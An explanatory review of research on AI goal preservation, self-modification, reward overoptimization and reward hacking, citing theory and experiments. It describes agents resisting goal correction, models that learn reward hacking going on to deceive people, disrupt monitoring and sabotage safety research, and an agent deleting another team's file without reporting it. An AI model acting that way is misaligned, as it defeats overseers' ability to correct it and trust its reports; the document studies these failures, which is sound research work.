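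Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have several "drives", including one to preserve its goals. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so designers might still be able to prevent it. Bostrom made the same argument but limited it to final goals. The paperclip maker would drop the subgoal of buying wire from one supplier if another became cheaper. He added that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. The paperclip maker loses nothing by deleting itself if a copy with the same goal takes over the factory.

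Bostrom also described cases in which an agent has a reason to change a final goal. If nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect its code to confirm this. It might delete part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter. It might also change a goal because it wants to become compassionate, or to please others who have views about its goals. In each case the change serves the agent's present goal, so these are not really counterexamples, but they show that "an AI will keep its goals" is only a rule of thumb.

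People seem much more relaxed about this and often let their values drift. Bostrom suggested that one reason is that they don't know precisely what their values are.

### Why both success and failure are dangerous

Goal preservation protects whatever goal the system has. Suppose the factory's owner wanted only as many paperclips as customers would buy, and now tries to correct the AI's goal. The correction would mean fewer paperclips, so the AI has the same reason to resist it as it had to reject staples. An early misspecification is then locked in. If goal preservation fails, the error may disappear, but so may a good goal.

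A system's goal might drift while the system is too weak to foresee the effects of changes to itself. Once it can foresee them, it would start to protect the goal it has drifted to. Developers would then have to correct the goal before the system became good at planning.

Making the AI uncertain about its objective does not fully solve this problem. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out that an AI that learns people's values would still have an incentive to protect its framework for learning them, even if that framework is flawed. They also expected such an AI to find gaps in any penalty for manipulation.

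### Three agents and a chess game

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument for goal preservation mathematically. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and also chooses the goal or the decision rule it will use at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
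- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal, but overlooks the fact that changing itself will change how it acts.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a changed version of itself would act.

In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the maximum score. Suppose it has ten games left and would win six of them by playing properly. After using the command it would have no reason to play well, and let's say it would lose every game. With one point per win, the agents evaluate their options as follows:

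| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it uses the command | Choice | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the command | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either | 6 or 0 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal | 6 |

The hedonistic agent expects ten points because its future self will consider every game perfect. The ignorant agent counts only real wins, but assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so the command seems to make no difference.

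Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a goal that is always satisfied is an optimal choice in every situation. At best, the agent is then indifferent to being shut down. At worst, it acts only to survive and keep its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may change itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original goal.

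Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal way of acting leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal way of acting is essentially safe in this sense, even when the agent breaks ties at random. Designers therefore don't need to penalize all self-modification, which would also discourage harmless changes such as making the code run faster.

The realistic agent also resists repair. Suppose the designers realise that they wanted a partner for beginners, which should lose half its games. With that goal, the agent would win five games instead of six, so it prefers to keep its current goal. The ignorant agent would accept the repair, but only because it doesn't object to changes in its goal, including harmful ones.

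The realistic agent can still go wrong in other ways. It might keep its goal but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports false wins. If its designers planned to improve its goal gradually through learning, it would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do and never makes a mistake in choosing.

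### What small mistakes can do

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption of perfect rationality. It examines agents that choose slightly worse actions than the best available, and agents whose goal, beliefs or weighting of the future against the present are slightly wrong. The possible loss can grow exponentially over time when the agent chooses worse actions, but not in the other cases, because the agent still makes the best choices by its own nearly correct standards.

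In their model, the agent can gain up to one point per step, and a point at each later step counts for γ (gamma) times as much as a point one step earlier. If γ is 0.9, the most it can gain from any moment onwards is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest amount by which a choice can fall short of the best one. By step *t*, the worst-case loss for an agent with imperfect choices is then

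loss = ε / γ^(*t* − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

The table sets each kind of error to 0.01. The formulas are accurate only up to a constant factor, so how the loss changes matters more than the exact figures.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss at step 1 | At step 51 | From step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 1.9 | 10 (everything) |
| Slightly wrong goal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
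| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The exponential growth comes from discounting. A loss of 1.9 points at step 51 is worth only about 0.01 points at step 1, because 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005. An agent that ignores hundredths of a point today may therefore accept a change to itself that ruins much of its later performance. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. With γ at 0.99, total loss becomes possible only after about 900 steps.

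Tětek and colleagues stressed that this is a worst case and that not every such agent would do this badly. Their agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and nobody corrects it. But every real system makes some imperfect choices, so the theorem about realistic agents does not guarantee that any real system will keep its goals.

The reassuring result about slightly wrong goals applies only if the agent's goal is close to the right one in every possible situation, not only in ordinary ones.

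### Trusting a successor that is smarter

If an AI could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter than it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A weak chess player who hires a grandmaster to play for her can't foresee the moves, but can have good reasons to expect a win. Similarly, an AI has to judge a smarter successor by its general properties. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that current methods might be able to check that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, and contrasted this with the harder task of checking an AI that commands a whole war.

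Since a mistake could be permanent, a cautious AI might require a mathematical proof that its successor is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to such a proof.

#### Löb's theorem

Löb showed that if a proof system can express basic arithmetic and statements about its own proofs, it can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

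If the system could prove that any proof it found of "1 = 2" would be correct, it could also prove that 1 = 2, and it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It can prove that a statement's proofs would be correct only if it can already prove the statement.

Suppose an AI called Anna acts only when she can prove, in a system T, that the action is safe. She is thinking of building Ben, who follows the same rule, also using T.

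1. Anna knows that Ben will act only if T proves that his action is safe.
2. She can't list his actions in advance, because he is smarter than she is.
3. To approve him, she has to get from "T proves that Ben's action is safe" to "Ben's action is safe", whatever the action turns out to be.
4. This step amounts to assuming that T is reliable, which T can't prove unless it is inconsistent.

So Anna can't approve Ben, even though his standards are exactly as high as hers. She has the same problem with her own future self, who will also rely on proofs she hasn't seen.

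Anna could use a stronger system that adds the assumption "T is reliable". She could then approve Ben, who uses only T, but Ben couldn't approve a successor that also uses T. If Anna's designers give her a hundred layers of such assumptions, each generation uses one up, and the hundred-and-first has none. Each successor has to rely on a weaker logic than its predecessor, even though it is supposed to be smarter.

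#### What the theorists achieved

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle, but only for restricted kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any result above a threshold. An agent that trusts its future self without good reason may instead put off a task forever, because it is always sure that it will do it later.

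Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection*, which they summarise in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argued that expected utility maximisation, the usual theory of rational choice, doesn't reflect the Vingean principle. They thought real AI was unlikely to base all its behaviour on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. They therefore clarified the problem and collected partial solutions, but did not design an AI that could safely improve itself.

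Later work has made some progress on this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein had been less optimistic, noting that many similar obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

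Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They had to assume that the world rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they think. One proof is for an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a future self whose choices it can't predict. Another is for a more realistic agent that chooses one response at a time. But that proof requires the agent's separate choices to fit together well, and Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

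#### Whether an AI needs proof

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the obstacle matters much in practice. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argued that people trust themselves because of their track record, not because they have proved that they are reliable. An AI could likewise treat its own judgement as strong evidence, which new information might overturn. If it shared people's values and could estimate consequences as well as they can, it could also estimate fairly well how good a particular successor would be. Christiano concluded that developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could leave it to that AI.

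This is a good reply to the claim that self-improvement is impossible without a proof, but it assumes an AI that already shares people's values and judges successors well. An AI that was overconfident about its successors would build them anyway. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models (2026)* also accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles limit self-improvement without ruling it out.

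### Testing successors instead of proving them safe

Developers could test each proposed change and let an automatic gate accept or reject it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the proposed programs can be of any kind, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two times out of three, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and find the more likely decision. Asking only for one good program from a list of candidates doesn't help either.

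A gate on self-modification can be perfectly safe if it rejects every change or, more usefully, if it accepts only changes it can verify, though it will then miss some real improvements. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof that every change preserves certain properties. This is promising for properties that programmers can define exactly, such as never deleting a file without permission, but they cannot yet define "keeps the intended goal" that exactly.

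Moser and colleagues also showed that guarantees return if the gate runs tests of limited length on a limited number of candidates. But these guarantees cover only the test score, and the researchers constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers true performance. For example, if each test lasts an hour, and each new version does slightly better than the last in the first hour but much worse afterwards, every version would pass the gate and the recorded scores would rise steadily.

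### The arithmetic of compounding

Small changes can add up to a large one over many revisions. If each revision independently has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the goal survives 100 revisions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each revision is 99.9% reliable, the chance is about 90%.

| Reliability of each revision | After 10 revisions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
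| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep a 90% chance that a goal survives all revisions, the error rate per revision has to fall tenfold whenever the number of revisions rises tenfold. It may be hard to know whether a system meets this standard, because distinguishing a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand takes thousands of trials, and a failure might not be visible at all.

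Nobody can measure how much of a goal is left after a revision, so the 99% is less meaningful when people read it as the share of the goal that survives each one. On that reading, 37% of the goal would remain after 100 revisions.

#### How many revisions there would be

Christiano thought it misleading to imagine billions of revisions and expected "tens" of important changes at most. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its work on designing AI would have made the earlier work obsolete. If each change had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would survive 30 changes with a probability of about 74%. That is much better than the 37% for 100 changes, but still alarming if failure would be catastrophic.

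Developers can also collect many small changes and release them together. Christiano estimated that waiting for a 30% improvement before each release would slow progress by less than a quarter. Developers then have fewer versions to check and more time for each. Grouping changes doesn't by itself make them safer, since a release with fifty edits has more places for an error than a release with one.

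#### When the simple model misleads

If each of 100 revisions independently has a 1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If instead there is a 1% chance that the method of revision has a basic flaw that ruins the goal, and every revision is otherwise safe, the chance of survival is 99%. Christiano pointed out that failures of related changes are highly correlated.

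If each revision moves the goal one step in a random direction, some steps cancel others, so the goal drifts from its starting point more slowly than if every step went the same way. After 100 revisions, it is typically about 10 steps away instead of 100.

Regular correction can limit how far a goal drifts. Suppose each revision adds one unit of drift, and a check after each revision removes half of the accumulated drift. The drift that remains after a check never exceeds one unit, however many revisions there are. But the check has to compare the new version with the original goal. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a difference of one unit, 100 revisions can all pass and leave the system 100 units from the original goal. Christiano suggested that older versions could watch newer ones at work, which is safest if some of the watchers are very old.

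An early change might make later errors more likely, for instance by making the system less careful about testing. If the first revision has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal and each revision multiplies that chance by 1.05, the goal has only about a 12% chance of surviving 50 revisions. If the risk stayed at 1% per revision, the goal would have about a 61% chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to the way a system improves itself can invalidate earlier checks and weaken human oversight, which would make later errors more likely.

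The table is therefore useful mainly as a warning that "99% reliable" may not be good enough. It doesn't show how far a real system will drift, because that depends on how errors are related and what corrects them. Researchers have begun to measure drift in current systems.

### How much of this applies to neural networks

The agents modeled by Everitt, Tětek and their colleagues have an explicit goal that they can consult whenever they consider a change. A neural network has no explicit goal, and as far as anyone knows, it cannot look up its own goals any more than its developers can. It may not be able to tell whether a change would alter its goals, so it can fail to preserve them even if it tries to.

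Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a system that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much each matters. If he is right, the theorems will describe future systems better than present ones. But the clarification could itself change the goal. If nothing in the system's network determines how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess, any number the system writes down adds something new to its goal.

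Ordinary training also differs from the self-modification in these models because an outside procedure, not the network, chooses how to adjust the weights. Everitt and colleagues excluded standard learning methods in which a system changes its behaviour as it gains experience. A network could protect its goals during training only by influencing the process, for example by behaving in ways that lead to smaller adjustments. It would have to understand that it was in training and plan accordingly.

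The theory is more relevant when an AI agent edits its own instructions, memory or tools, or runs the training of its successor. Pu and colleagues describe systems that make all these kinds of lasting changes. Written instructions are the easiest to protect, since a person or a program can compare two versions line by line. Copying a network exactly also preserves its goals, whatever they are.

An AI that trains a new network as its successor has much the same problem as human developers, because it has to specify what it wants and can't be sure what the successor will learn. If it wants to preserve its goals, it would have a reason not to train a successor that might pursue different ones. It might still go ahead if it failed to notice the risk, had no strong goals about the distant future, or was following a developer's instructions.

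The result about automatic gates applies most widely, because it covers any program, including a neural network together with the code that runs it. But it relies on a candidate designed to defy the gate. An ordinary update wouldn't defy the gate unless the process that produced it favoured updates that exploit the gate's weaknesses, as optimising for the gate's approval might.

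## Experiments on flawed objectives as optimisation and capability increase

The theorems about proxy objectives describe idealised agents, and only experiments can show whether neural networks behave the same way. It helps to separate optimisation pressure from capability, because a weak system under heavy pressure may fail quite differently from a strong system under light pressure. Two early experiments from 2022 concentrated on different factors, one on optimisation pressure and the other on capability.

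### A true score that rises and then falls

Companies that train chatbots on human ratings can't ask people to rate every answer. Instead, they train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers the reward model favours. The reward model is a proxy objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this proxy is optimised more strongly.

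Doing this with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so the three researchers, all at OpenAI, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as correct by definition. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

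They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger *n* means more pressure. In reinforcement learning, an automatic procedure adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. The researchers measured how far behaviour had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The true score starts at zero and followed these curves:

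best-of-*n*: true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much good the optimisation does at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws catch up with it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the best-of-*n* curve, and the proxy score rises by one point per unit of *d*. (Real proxy scores were harder to model, but eventually rose in roughly a straight line.)

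| *d* | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

The answers are best when *d* is 5. At 10 they are no better than before the optimisation, although the proxy score has doubled since the peak. A developer who sees only the proxy column can't tell where the peak was. If β were 0.05, the peak would come at 10 and reach 5 points. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so answers kept improving under more optimisation. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

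Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. A parabola in *d* fitted those results about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. Gao and colleagues found no equally neat law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

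Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length indefinitely. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. The straight-line formula in the earlier two-goods example failed for the same reason. Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain a fall in the true score, because they only make the gains smaller than the proxy score suggests.

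Developers can respond by periodically collecting new ratings and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the true score, if α and β stayed the same. On the reinforcement-learning curve with α at 1, β at 0.5 and *d* at 7.4, one round leaves the true score at about zero, while four rounds bring it to about 5. They didn't test this prediction, and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short. Like the regular check-ins in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the remedy requires people who can still tell good results from bad ones.

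Unlike greater optimisation pressure, greater capability made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started better and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same *d*, with almost the same gap between its proxy and true scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

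### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied capability directly. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations, trained networks of very different sizes on each, and scored the results by the true reward.

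| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
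| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

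Some invented numbers show why this raises the reward. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If it merges, the ten drive at 90 km/h and it drives at 60, an average of 87. If it stays where it is, the ten drive at 100 and it stands still at 0, so the average rises to 91 and the reward goes up with it. But if the trip is 10 km long and the stranded car takes an hour, the average travel time also rises, from 7 minutes to 11.

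Pan and colleagues called such shifts phase transitions. They were hard to predict from smaller networks, because the bad strategy didn't appear at all below a certain size. These experiments illustrate, on a tiny scale, Yudkowsky's worry that tests of a weaker system won't show how a stronger one will behave.

Factors other than network size also mattered. Finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward, and better information about infections lowered it slightly. In *Riverraid*, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such problem. In most cases the flawed reward correlated strongly with the true reward, even in the trained agents, so a reward did not have to be wildly wrong to cause harm.

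Two of the five failures are less alarming than they look in the table. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which a poorer patient might not want to pay for. Some people would prefer the larger network's behaviour in both of these cases, though hardly anyone would prefer it in the case of the stranded car.

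Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Guessing would score 50% on their measure, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

Model size mattered here, though it had hardly mattered in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. One plausible reason is that Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting behaviour, while Pan and colleagues let larger networks move as far as training took them. The traffic simulation also contained a drastic strategy for a better network to discover, whereas a language model that answers one question at a time may have had nothing comparable available.

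### Consistent errors and random ones

The argument for catastrophe requires a system that keeps pursuing the wrong goal, not one that merely makes mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for a way to tell the two apart. For most tasks they ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first model looks as if it is aiming at something else. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share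 of average squared error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

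The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

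From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal steadily. They give two reasons. First, a language model's output feeds back into what it does next, and hardly any systems that work like this optimise a fixed objective, so it is hard to train one that does. Second, random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts removes most of the variance in quiz answers, but an agent can't do this when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database.

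RobertM (2026) immediately criticised this prediction in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the paper switches between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the everyday one. He added that the paper's conclusions about future alignment would have been unjustified even if the experiments had come out the other way. A numerical example supports his objection to the use of the word. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a new model has 1 of each. The new model is better on both measures, yet its error-incoherence is 50%, up from the old model's 20%.

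Other critics questioned different parts of the inference. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also have a plausible explanation unrelated to the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but distinguishes at least three mechanisms behind it, each with its own remedy. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* finds the premise odd because the AI industry competes to keep its models coherent over ever longer tasks. One could also object that varied behaviour is compatible with a fixed goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night but always wants to get in.

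Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believed that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, so they could observe little of the second gap. They worry that this gap would come to dominate where objectives are poor, because the other errors shrink as models improve, and they call for more work on reward hacking and misspecification. The paper is some evidence against a model developing a stable goal of its own, but it offers little evidence about the danger that a model learns exactly what a flawed specification rewards.

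### When cheating spreads

In the 2022 experiments, a flawed reward worsened performance on the task itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025, found wider effects. ("Production RL" is the reinforcement learning a company uses for its actual products.) According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, learning to reward hack made models far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who judged such a model by its conversation would have thought the problem solved.

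The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique the researchers call inoculation prompting. A model that hacks with permission is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the technique works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that its inventors recommend it only alongside other defences.

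Deliberately training a model on minor reward hacks can also lead it to more harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 to reward hack on tasks where this did only minor harm. On tasks where the model could hack only by causing significant harm, its hacking rate rose from 28% to 78%. When the training included only tasks without oversight, the rate of hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Researchers trained these models on examples of reward hacking, so the figures measure how far it can generalise, not how often ordinary training produces it.

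An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, bears more directly on optimisation pressure. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 model a set of assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the proxy objective, the grader's reward, over what users and developers wanted, and did so increasingly as training went on.

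Thorstad collected sensible answers from GPT-4o about curing cancer, but they do not show whether a model that understands people's intentions will act on them. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, suggest that at least some models often do not. In 2025, METR recorded reward hacking in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 80% of runs when it added a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when it asked for only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

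### Training on reasons

Good behaviour can also generalise. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

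The commuter who follows the crowd would likewise gain nothing from more practice at her home station, but an explanation of the signs would help her at any station. The experiment is encouraging because it suggests that developers can influence how a model generalises without having to foresee every situation.

But this is not the usual result. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiment, since a method can work in one study while most attempts fail. Together, the warning and the experiment make it hard to predict whether particular training will hold outside the cases people have checked.

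### Whether more capable models cheat more

If greater capability simply led to more reward hacking, the most capable models would cheat most. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which someone asks an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion.

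| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models do not always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within one company, Claude Opus 5.5 also cheats less than Claude Opus 5. The small differences may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 63%.

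The companies with the best models may also put the most effort into training them not to cheat, so the table doesn't show that capability itself makes models more honest. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would have to vary capability and keep the training the same, as Pan and colleagues did with their much smaller networks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear trend. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to break the rules in some of the hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. AISI concluded that cheating depends a good deal on the details of a model's training,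 not only on its raw capability.

Other tests gave conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero's review, the software company Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same trend, except for Anthropic's models, while SpecBench showed the opposite trend. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks.

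Task difficulty may explain some of this confusion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. Rogero highlights its finding that models which behave on the standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions. A capable model may therefore look honest on a fixed set of tasks because it can do them properly. For a superhuman system, the hacking rate that matters is the one on tasks at the limit of its ability.

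*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate reached 94% when the cheat had been accepted and was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rates measured on single agents, such as Gray Swan's, may therefore be too low for agents that work in teams.

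### From test results to superhuman systems

An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 tasks. Most of those cheats would be trivial, but a deleted file and an attack on a power grid each count as one cheat in that percentage. The danger depends on how much harm the worst cheats could do, which AISI points out could grow with capability even if the rate stayed the same.

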